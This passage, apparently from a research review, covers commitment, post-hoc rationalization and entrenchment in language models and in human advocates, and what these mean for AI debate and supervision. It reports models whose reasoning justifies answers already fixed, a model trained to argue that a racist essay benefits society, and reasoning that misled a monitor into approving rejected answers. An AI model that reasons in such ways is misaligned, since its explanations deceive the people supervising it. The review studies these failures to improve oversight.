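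Model size matters as well as question difficulty. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 answering the same recall questions, the probe could detect the answer earliest in the largest model. A more capable model may therefore explain more of its answers after the fact, because more questions are easy for it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the sentence at which a model settles on an answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer, and measured its confidence. They left out questions that the model got right without reasoning. When gpt-oss-20b worked on competition mathematics, its confidence mostly rose in one jump, typically 4.6 times as large as the next biggest. Depending on the question set, the jump came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, but only 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma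 4 model's.

Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b often held a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it. Math solutions where this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. So models can revise a tentative answer while they reason, at least when they haven't been asked to state it.

After the jump, the model often kept writing about doubts and checks, with little effect on its answer. Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in this later text, and 95% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept only the text up to the jump and altered a fifth of its numbers, 61% stayed the same. The comparison is a little unfair, because in the first case the model still had its unaltered earlier work. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text has some influence.

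Boppana and colleagues found that phrases like "wait, let me check" appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal answer shifted substantially at some point, but not consistently at the moment of the shift. A supervisor who reads such a phrase in a transcript therefore can't assume that the model is reconsidering at that moment.

### A wrong answer that long reasoning rarely fixed

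A model that settles early on an answer wastes some text if the answer is right, but the danger for a supervisor is that the answer is wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied one such case. A user who wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away asks whether to walk or drive there. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the question 210 times, varying the instructions and switching the model's extended thinking on or off. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation 6 times. Of its clear recommendations, 95% were wrong. Each figure in the table comes from 20 runs. The table leaves out ten runs in which the model always picked its most likely next word; it recommended walking in all ten.

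| Instructions | Wrong without extended thinking | Wrong with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| A role | 90% | 90% |
| A role and a fixed answer format | 100% | 100% |
| A role and a user profile | 100% | 85% |
| A role, the format and the profile | 100% | 85% |

The STAR format has slots for the situation, the task, the action and the result. Jo suggests that filling in the "Action" slot early locks the model into its answer. The evidence for this is thin. Answers were wrong in 100% of runs with the profile and no format, and in 85% of runs with one set of instructions that included the format, a difference of three runs. The format also asks for the situation and the task before the action, so it isn't really an instruction to answer first.

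Extended thinking helped a little, since 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs that used it. At first it seemed to help much more, but most of the apparent improvement came from runs that hit Jo's limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) before they reached an answer. That part of the improvement disappeared with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

In one of the longer runs, the model weighed walking speed, weather and effort. It also wrote "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe..." but never worked out where the car was.

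Jo also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Given activations from just before Qwen3-8B stated its answer, the oracle output "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in "walk" and in 5 of 6 that ended in "drive". On unrelated text it output "walk" only 17% of the time. This suggests that Qwen3-8B favours "walk" by default and occasionally switches to "drive" late. But the samples are tiny, and the oracle was reliable only when Jo asked it to choose between "walk" and "drive".

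The experiment covered only one question and one small model. Jo had also planned to measure whether the answer came before the reasoning, but dropped the measure because it wasn't accurate enough. The results could therefore reflect a misreading that affects both the reasoning and the answer, in which case their order would make little difference.

### Reasoning bent by training

Training can also set the conclusion a model argues for. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a fixed tendency, such as choosing the riskier of two options or complying with harmful requests. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less and less. It also produced more motivated reasoning, which plays up the reasons for a conclusion the reasoner already wants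 and plays down those against it. In one case, it argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

The reward never depended on the quality of the reasoning. The model learned which conclusions earned reward, and when the principles conflicted with those conclusions, it reinterpreted the principles. A debater or consultant rewarded for winning might learn to reinterpret inconvenient evidence in the same way.

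In most of the tasks, Howe and Carroll had the model say what it thought was the right response before it went through the principles. Answering first could have caused the motivated reasoning, so they also ran a version with stricter instructions and no opening answer. In that version, the model followed the principles more often on average, but in most tasks it still drifted away from them as training went on. Committing first may have made the problem worse, though the stricter wording could also explain the difference, and in either case the training produced most of the drift.

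They ran each experiment once, on a single small model, and rewarded only the unwanted behaviour, which no developer would do on purpose. They also found that the reasoning could mislead a small monitoring model into approving answers it had correctly rejected when given them without the reasoning.

### Showing a model its own answer

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) comes closer than any of this to showing what happens when a model states an answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked three small models multiple-choice questions and hinted at one of the options by attributing it to an expert, marking it as correct in a hidden-looking tag, or inserting a reply such as "The answer is (A)" as if the model had already given it. The inserted reply was the most effective at making models switch to the hinted option and argue for it. However, the prompts weren't quite equivalent,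 because models were told to "explain your reasoning" after the inserted reply but to think step by step in the other prompts.

Before a model began reasoning, a probe could partly predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer. The probe did about as well as a small monitoring model that read the whole chain of thought. In one test with an expert's hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin also measured how well a probe could identify the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. It was 99% accurate at the start, near chance in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint before answering.

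A cleaner way to test commitment is to show the model the same question twice, once with its first answer visible and once without it. This works with models because researchers can delete a model's answer from its input, whereas people remember what they chose. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*.

In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then got a second turn in which it could change its answer. On that turn, its first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also included advice from another model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also replaced by "xx". The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy.

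Without advice, Gemma never changed its first answer when that answer was visible. When the answer was hidden, Gemma gave a different one on roughly 12% of questions, partly because its responses vary at random. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible.

This is choice-supportive bias, and it affected confidence as well as choices. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, not from what it wrote. With no advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when its first answer was hidden, but about 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, though it had learned nothing new. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to answers they could see.

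To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible text, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer about 75% of the time, compared with 9% when it saw its real answer, so the question still affected its response. But it kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The most informative test changed only who had supposedly given the answer. When the prompt credited the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma switched 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden, which is no meaningful difference. The bias therefore depended on whose answer it was, which wouldn't happen if any visible answer acted as an anchor. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the model's drive to stay consistent with its own choices.

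*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar effect in six open models. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Their confidence was more accurate when their own answers were presented to them as the user's.

This is the best evidence that commitment itself can entrench a model, because only the visibility or ownership of the answer changes while the question and the advice stay the same. But it doesn't match the situation that the entrenchment account describes, since the model wasn't writing a case for its answer and faced only disagreement, without new facts about the question.

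### Giving way to criticism

The same experiment revealed an opposite fault. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The model should keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to disagreement, on average, 2.58 times as strongly as it should under the formula. In this example, a reaction that strong would lower its confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. It reacted to agreement about 1.1 times as strongly as it should.

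An adviser that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers provides no information. Gemma still usually switched its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught models to defer to whoever they are talking to.

The two faults partly cancel out. When the adviser disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, Gemma was 30 points less confident in that answer than it should have been; when the answer was visible, it was only 9 points too confident. Showing Gemma its first answer gave it some protection against an objection that deserved little weight. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement here, after giving up right answers as readily as wrong ones in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

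This makes it hard for a supervisor to tell why a model changed its answer. If an engineer asks "are you sure?" and the model withdraws its "no", it may have noticed the unchecked input, or it may only be reacting to the engineer's doubt. Asking the model how confident it is may not help. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the confidence models report is more closely related to their readiness to commit than to whether they are right.

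### Fixing a judgment from the evidence alone

If models abandon their judgments too easily, recording a judgment early could protect it. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested early commitment by a judge model in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*. They wrote 100 cases in which search results mixed safe and dangerous advice. Five models discussed each case, and the judge read the evidence and the discussion before choosing what to recommend.

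The judge model had the same evidence in every case. It never chose the dangerous advice when it saw only the evidence, or after a balanced discussion. It chose that advice in all 100 cases when three of the five debaters argued for it, and again in all 100 when those debaters sounded certain and the others hedged. When one of those debaters was given an impressive job title, the judge chose the dangerous advice in 86 cases.

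Their remedy has three main steps:

1. The judge reads only the evidence, sorts it into safe and unsafe, and records a decision.
2. A filter removes names, job titles and expressions of certainty from the discussion.
3. The judge reads the filtered discussion and may depart from its recorded decision only if the discussion turns up verifiable evidence that it hadn't considered.

When the majority was dangerous, the judge adopted the bad advice in 2% of cases. In a separate comparison, the full method let through 5%, and leaving out the first step, early commitment, raised this to 16%. That is still far below 100%, so the other steps provide a good deal of protection without early commitment, which Mao and colleagues call indispensable.

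Banning the judge from changing its decision brought the figure to zero. This was almost guaranteed, because the judge's decision from the evidence alone was safe in every case. Ignoring the discussion would have worked just as well. The experiment included no cases in which the judge was wrong at first and a debater could have corrected it, so it can't show the downsides of this kind of commitment.

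Still, the method differs in useful ways from telling a model to answer first. The judge commits after studying the evidence, isn't rewarded for defending its decision, and knows what would justify a change. An engineer's model could work the same way. It would search the code, record "no flaw found" with a list of the functions it checked, and reopen the question only if someone pointed to a function not on the list or a check it got wrong.

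### What "answer first" can still change

If a model's answer is already fixed by the time it finishes reading the question, telling it to answer first will rarely change that answer. On the social questions in the experiment by Cox and colleagues, models were right 86% of the time whether or not they reasoned. Telling a model to reason first wouldn't make a fixed answer any less fixed, and might make the explanation look like an investigation. If the answer comes first, readers can at least see that the rest is a defence of it.

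On harder questions, the same instruction forces a guess. The largest Gemma model in that experiment solved 65% of the ordering puzzles when it answered at once and 90% when it reasoned first. After a forced guess, the model can also see its own answer, which was enough to make Gemma 3 more confident and less likely to switch. The instruction therefore does the most harm when the model hasn't yet decided. A model that can reason privately before committing to an answer avoids the guess, and developers with access to its activations could use a probe to check that it has settled on an answer before they ask it to commit.

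Even a model that has already decided may become harder to persuade once it has stated its answer. A developer could reduce this effect by giving the answer to a fresh copy of the model and presenting it as somebody else's, but this wouldn't correct a mistake that every copy makes. For example, a second copy of Qwen3-8B would probably also recommend walking to the car wash. If two copies debated the question and chose their own sides, most likely neither would argue for driving. Assigning that side to one of them would at least ensure that the debate included the argument.

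## Experiments on people who must argue for a side

Assigning someone a side to defend ensures that somebody argues for it, but the advocate may also come to believe it. Researchers have tested this on people for decades, often by assigning sides at random so that the people on each side start with the same beliefs on average. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the role. These experiments can't settle how a language model would behave, but they vary when a commitment happens and who makes it, which most experiments on AI debaters don't.

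### Debaters who persuade themselves

Competitive debaters don't choose their side. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele used this in *Self-Persuasion* (2022) to test whether debaters come to believe what they have to argue. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. Each debater learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without doing research, and then debated for about an hour.

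One motion was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Just before the debate, debaters estimated the probability that a related factual statement was true. One such statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in Europe's passport-free zone. Each statement would help one side if true. Debaters also estimated the probability that the proposing side would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Because this excluded their own debate, it measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers to both questions raised their chance of winning a cash prize.

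| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposing side | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence that the proposing side wins elsewhere | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |

The later confidence figure comes only from the two online tournaments, where the gap before the debate was 6.9 points. A third measure, how debaters divided money between charities, showed no clear gap before the debate and a small one after it.

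These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation for facts and for confidence. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They suspect that journals favoured laboratory studies with large effects and that laboratory researchers picked topics likely to produce them. Arguing for a side also reduced accuracy only modestly. At the online tournaments, debaters had about a 65% chance of winning the prize, compared with 69% for adjudicators, who had no side.

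Hearing the other side for an hour didn't clearly shrink the gap between debaters assigned to opposite sides. The experiment had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could have missed a smaller fall. Debaters could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side afterwards, up from 2.8, so they had been listening. Debate did shrink the gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics matched the motion and those whose politics didn't, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the gap between the assigned sides lasted while the political one shrank because debaters spent the hour defending their assigned sides, and many were arguing against their own politics. The next day, the factual gap between the assigned sides was still 80% as large as it had been just after the debate.

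Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a smaller factual gap than the rest, about 4 points compared with 10, but their confidence gap was no smaller. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Adjudicators, many of them former debaters, predicted the size of the confidence gap almost exactly and overestimated the factual gap, so the bias persists in a community that knows about it.

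One-sided preparation partly explains these effects. On average, debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they apparently didn't allow for having searched harder for arguments on their own side. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on confidence but only 14% of the effect on factual beliefs. A model assigned a side also prepares one-sidedly, though its beliefs may not shift as a result.

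### Learning the role before or after the evidence

If one-sided preparation causes the bias, people who study the evidence before they have a side should be less biased. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports the closest human test of this. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 over a collision. They predicted what a real judge had awarded, earning a bonus if they were close, and said what settlement a neutral person would think fair. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

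Some participants learned whether they were the plaintiff or the defendant before they read the file. The others learned their role only after they had read it and written down both judgments. Autor (2006), in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the design was used because it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

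When participants knew their role from the start, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it late. Knowing their role early also widened the gap between the two sides' estimates of the judge's award and of a fair settlement, by about one standard deviation in each case.

The estimates are weaker evidence about timing than they seem. Participants in the late group gave theirs before they had a role, so future plaintiffs and defendants could differ only by chance. The comparison therefore shows that people are biased by a role they have in mind while reading, but not that reading first protects them once they have a role. Settlement is a better test because everyone had a role by then. But the late group had also written down a neutral estimate, which may have helped as much as reading before they had a role. The same uncertainty applies to the judge model in Mao and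 colleagues' study that recorded a decision from the evidence alone.

Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the effect on settlement was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success because the effect was in the same direction and bias in how participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for it. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects on the two estimates fell from 1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations to 0.65 and 0.39. The replication therefore supports the claim that roles bias how people read a file, but it leaves open how much assigning roles after the reading improves what people do next.

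Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested 391 law students in a classroom exercise, a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case. The students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as a justice. Afterwards they predicted who would win. More than half of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, but fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers did. The share of justices who did was in between.

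In five of the six semesters, students had read and discussed the basic law of insider trading before they got their roles, and had at most 40 minutes with the case itself. They were still biased, so knowing the background beforehand isn't enough to prevent bias. In the remaining semester, students got their roles five days in advance, and the bias was somewhat smaller. Spamann didn't randomise when students got their roles, and the reading materials changed too, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of timing. It does count against the idea that bias takes days of work on a case to develop.

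In two semesters, a random half of the students saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect.

A more specific instruction worked much better in the motorcycle case. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had half of 49 pairs list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the rest, and the average gap between their predictions of the award was $4,676, against $21,783. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had changed nothing, because they expected it in their opponent and thought they were immune. With so few pairs, the true effect could be much smaller. Still, looking for weaknesses in one's own case directly addresses one-sided preparation, which a general reminder to be neutral doesn't.

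### Bias before any arguing

Advocates' beliefs may change even if they never prepare a case. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) ran ten experiments with 3,104 people, eight with online workers and two with practising lawyers. In one, participants read about Harrison, a finance chief on trial for embezzling $1.5 million, and the story told them whether he was guilty. The experimenters then randomly assigned each participant to prosecute or defend him in a game. Players would "disprove" evidence by pressing the space bar to clear the word "INNOCENT" or "GUILTY" from the screen.

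Participants rated how much Harrison's good and bad acts, such as returning extra change or stealing a bike, reflected his true self. Defenders gave the good acts an average of 7.2 and the bad acts 4.8, while prosecutors gave the good acts 5.9 and the bad acts 6.4. The role had much the same effect whether Harrison was guilty or innocent, even though participants had no evidence to weigh and the game didn't require them to argue.

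In the first experiment with lawyers, 200 lawyers imagined working either for a man accused of publishing a chemical company's trade secrets or for the company suing him. They wrote a few lines about what they would find fulfilling in the job but didn't argue the case. The man's lawyers rated his good acts as reflecting his true self more than his bad ones, by 1.0 points. The company's lawyers rated his bad acts higher, by about 0.5 points. Another 200 lawyers could win $200 for correctly guessing whether he had stolen the secrets, and the two sides still differed by 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 in the first experiment. This is a weak test of whether money removes the bias, because the prize depended on the guess about the theft and not on the ratings of character.

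One experiment also measured behaviour. Participants who expected to make an advertisement for or against a candidate could first add up to five cents to the candidate's earnings for each honest quiz answer and subtract up to five for each dishonest one. Supporters rewarded honesty with 4.1 cents and fined dishonesty 3.0, while opponents rewarded honesty with 3.6 and fined dishonesty 4.2. However, the opponents were also competing with the candidate for a $5 prize, and that rivalry could explain some of the difference.

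If beliefs shift this early, a biased search for arguments can't be the only cause. But nobody can check what a person's "true self" is, so people's interests can easily affect how they see it. The factual questions at the debating tournaments are better evidence that advocates end up making mistakes.

### Does choosing something change what people think of it?

These participants were all assigned their sides, and choosing a side might create an attachment that being assigned one doesn't. The classic experiment on this is Brehm's *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). Brehm had 225 women students rate household items such as a toaster and a desk lamp, choose one of two items as a gift, and rate everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had started out nearly equal. The ratings didn't move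 apart this way among women who received a gift without choosing.

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Someone who has turned down a good lamp can feel better by deciding it wasn't so good.

For half a century, researchers took the spread as evidence that choices change preferences. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that it would appear even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman's real liking for the toaster is 7 and for the lamp 5, but she hurries and rates both 6. She then picks the toaster because she likes it more. On average, she will next rate the toaster 7 and the lamp 5, a rise of 1 and a fall of 1. Another woman who rated both 6 may prefer the lamp, and for her the lamp's rating will rise. These errors don't cancel out, because the researcher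 sorts the items into "chosen" and "rejected" according to the preferences that the first ratings missed.

Brehm's comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because the women in it made no choice that would have sorted their items by real preference. Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. The items people went on to choose still rose between the two ratings, and the ones they rejected fell, even though the choice came too late to affect either rating.

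Later experiments avoid this problem. Some subtract the spread among people who choose after both ratings from the spread among people who choose between them. Others keep people's real preferences from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing on a screen too fast to see, but the screen showed only nonsense. They still rated a destination higher after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had made the choice. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, combined 43 studies that avoid Chen and Risen's problem and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

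So the effect is real, though the original experiment couldn't have shown it. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar choice-supportive bias in Gemma, and it also depended on who had supposedly made the choice. But neither Brehm's participants nor Sharot's had to argue for what they chose.

Having a choice may matter less when people do argue. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view, and others wrote a neutral one. Among those arguing against their own view, experimenters stressed to some that they were free to refuse and gave others little sense of choice. Dissonance theory predicts that only people who feel free will shift their attitudes much, since the others can blame the experimenter. Attitudes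 differed between people who argued against their own view and people who wrote a neutral essay, but the sense of choice made no significant difference. Even participants who were told they could refuse did not choose which side to argue. Still, the experiment is large-scale evidence that arguing for an assigned side can shift people's attitudes even when they feel they had little choice.

### Evidence that arrives after a decision

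Liking a toaster more after choosing it is harmless. The bigger worry for supervision is that people who have made a decision will misread the information that follows. Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Decisions Reduce Sensitivity to Subsequent Information*, using a task that had a right answer and involved no arguing. People watched a series of numbers and estimated the average at the end. Partway through, they sometimes had to say whether the average so far was high or low, and sometimes just pressed a key.

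If x₁ is the average of the numbers before the interruption and x₂ the average of an equally long series after it, the final estimate is roughly

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where both weights should be one half. After a decision, w₂ fell, and the estimates became less accurate. Bronfman and colleagues also considered whether a decision simply pushes the estimate towards the chosen answer by a fixed amount. The two explanations predict different things. If the later numbers all go up by 10, the estimate should rise by 5. A fixed push wouldn't change that, but with a weight of 0.4 the estimate rises by only 4. Their data fitted the lower weight better. People became less responsive to later evidence in general.

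*Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) reports a more selective effect. Participants watched two clouds of moving dots. After the first, they judged which side of a reference line the dots were moving towards, and after the second, they estimated the average direction of both. The second cloud influenced the estimate more when it agreed with the earlier judgment than when it didn't. The same pattern appeared when people averaged numbers. In *Choices Change the Temporal Weighting of Decision Evidence* (2021), Talluri and other colleagues again compared a real judgment with a meaningless key press, and again found that only the judgment made people less sensitive to the evidence that followed.

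Of the experiments with people, these come closest to isolating entrenchment, because the participants had formed their own view, had no audience and gained nothing by defending it. Making a judgment midway through the task was enough to distort how they used the rest of the evidence. The samples were small, although each person completed many trials, and the tasks took seconds. Someone who spends an hour on a program has more time to notice a mistake but also a stronger motive to overlook it.

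If deciding makes people less sensitive to all new evidence, an engineer who has concluded that the code is safe will underrate further signs of both safety and danger. If it makes people less sensitive only to evidence against their decision, the engineer will still take in the reassuring evidence, and each new batch of mixed findings will make the conclusion seem better supported than it is.

### Expecting to justify an answer

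People who commit to an answer usually also have to defend it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping with Accountability*, separated the two by having students write down their thoughts on controversial political issues either before or after stating their own positions. Some students answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their views to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose views they didn't know.

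The researchers scored the thoughts for integrative complexity, a measure of how far someone recognises several considerations and works out how they relate. Students who hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know the audience's views scored highest. They seemed to anticipate objections from any direction. Uncommitted students who knew the audience's views tended to move their own position towards them, which spared them that effort. Students who had already stated a position spent most of their effort defending it.

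The positions were the students' own, so this experiment applies to sides that people choose. It suggests that expecting a challenge can improve people's thinking before they answer, but makes it more defensive once their answer is on record. Hiding the audience's opinion also matters, as it did for the models that Carro and colleagues tested.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reached a similar conclusion from a larger body of research in their review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. Accountability encourages self-criticism mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views, and when the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how people reached their answer. Audiences that care only about the outcome, such as a judge who rewards a debater for winning, tend not to encourage self-criticism.

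Complex thinking can still be inaccurate, though. A student may see six sides of a tax proposal and still choose the wrong one. The political questions in the 1989 experiment had no answers to check against, so researchers need problems with known right answers to measure accuracy.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used such problems in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. One described a shop that sells apples, none of them organic, and asked what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of it isn't organic. Participants chose an answer to each problem and wrote an argument for it. They then saw other people's answers and arguments and decided whether to change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real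 answer and argument as another person's.

Many participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% rejected it in one experiment and 58% in the other. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so they were catching weaknesses they had let through when they made the argument, not just being hostile to someone they thought was a stranger.

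However, the trick made participants believe both that the argument came from someone else and that it contradicted an answer they had given. Some of the rejections may therefore show loyalty to a commitment they only thought they had made, which would be another form of entrenchment. Loyalty can't easily explain why participants were more likely to reject bad arguments than good ones, and that result is more useful for anyone designing a debate. Presenting a model's answer to a fresh copy of the model as somebody else's relies on the same difference between writing an argument and checking one.

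### When one-sided argument helps

Mercier and Sperber (2011) built a theory on this difference in *Why Do Humans Reason?* They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, both to produce arguments that persuade them and to evaluate the arguments they make. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against the conclusion, so we would expect speakers to produce one-sided arguments. A listener benefits from telling good arguments from bad, because gullible listeners get misled and stubborn ones miss useful information.

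On this view, bias can make a group more efficient. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a program is safe. Each could search for evidence on both sides, but they would duplicate much of the work. If each looks only for evidence for their own view and then listens fairly to the other, they cover the same ground with less effort. But when people reason alone, or only with people who agree with them, they collect reasons for a view that nobody has challenged.

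Mercier and Sperber's best example is a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. Most people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people get it right alone, compared with about 80% of small groups. It helps if one member has noticed the 7, since the reason is easy to follow once explained.

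The theory also fits the debaters who believed in their own side after preparing it. Schwardmann and colleagues note that this self-persuasion could be a by-product of searching for arguments to use on others. It may also occur because believing a case makes a speaker more convincing. There was weak evidence that debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly better. If this effect is real, adjudicators were partly rewarding conviction, which is not evidence that a randomly assigned side is right.

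Mercier and Sperber's case depends on people recognising a good argument when they hear one and wanting the right answer more than they want to win. Both are easy with the card puzzle but not with political motions, and an hour of skilled argument left the debaters about as far apart as before. This result doesn't directly test the theory's claim about how people evaluate arguments, because the debaters were there to win and the surveys didn't measure whether the adjudicators' own beliefs became more accurate.

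The card groups also differ from most AI debates in that nobody assigned their members an answer. Someone who began by defending the 4 could drop it after hearing the reason for the 7. In a debate where debaters lose by switching, only the judge is free to act on the better argument.

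## Evidence on judges who take a position early

A judge can act on the better argument, but may already hold a position before hearing it. Debate researchers often record that position as a baseline. Crime laboratories also ask for an early opinion, but they do so to get it before anyone else's opinion can influence it.

Recording an early view could help a judge stay independent or make the judge stick to a mistake, and both can look like a refusal to change one's mind. Suppose the engineer reads some of the code and writes down "probably a flaw" before the model answers "no flaw". If the record helps the engineer stay independent, the engineer should keep that view when the model is wrong and drop it when the model is right, whereas an engineer who has become attached to the view will keep it in both cases. A study must therefore include both good and bad advice to distinguish the two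 effects.

The evidence partly supports the hypothesis that the outcome depends on who sees the record. A private note gives the engineer something to compare with the model's answer, and nobody will hold the engineer to it, whereas announcing the same opinion to colleagues puts the engineer's reputation at stake. The students who turned defensive after stating a position they expected to justify fit the part about announced opinions, but the rest of the evidence fits the hypothesis less well.

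### Judges who answer before the debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know much about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters never saw the participant's first answer. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

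Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. However, the debate group started with lower accuracy, so it had more mistakes to correct. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could also be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition.

The debate result shows that people who have recorded an answer can still change it for the better. Because every participant recorded an answer first, we can't tell whether doing so made them slower to change their minds. If it made them give later evidence less weight, as in the experiments on averaging numbers, the debates would have helped more without the first question. But answering first might also have made people notice how little they knew and so read more carefully. To test this, researchers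 would have to let a random half of the judges go straight to the debate.

Judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more from it than confident judges did. This is consistent with entrenchment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it's only weak evidence.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics. They assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. Judges recorded an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it at about 60%. Debate's advantage over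 consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges and 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point difference could be chance.

The consultancy sessions are the more revealing ones here, because the consultant sometimes argued for the judge's recorded answer and sometimes against it.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 10% |
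| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 19% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 51% |

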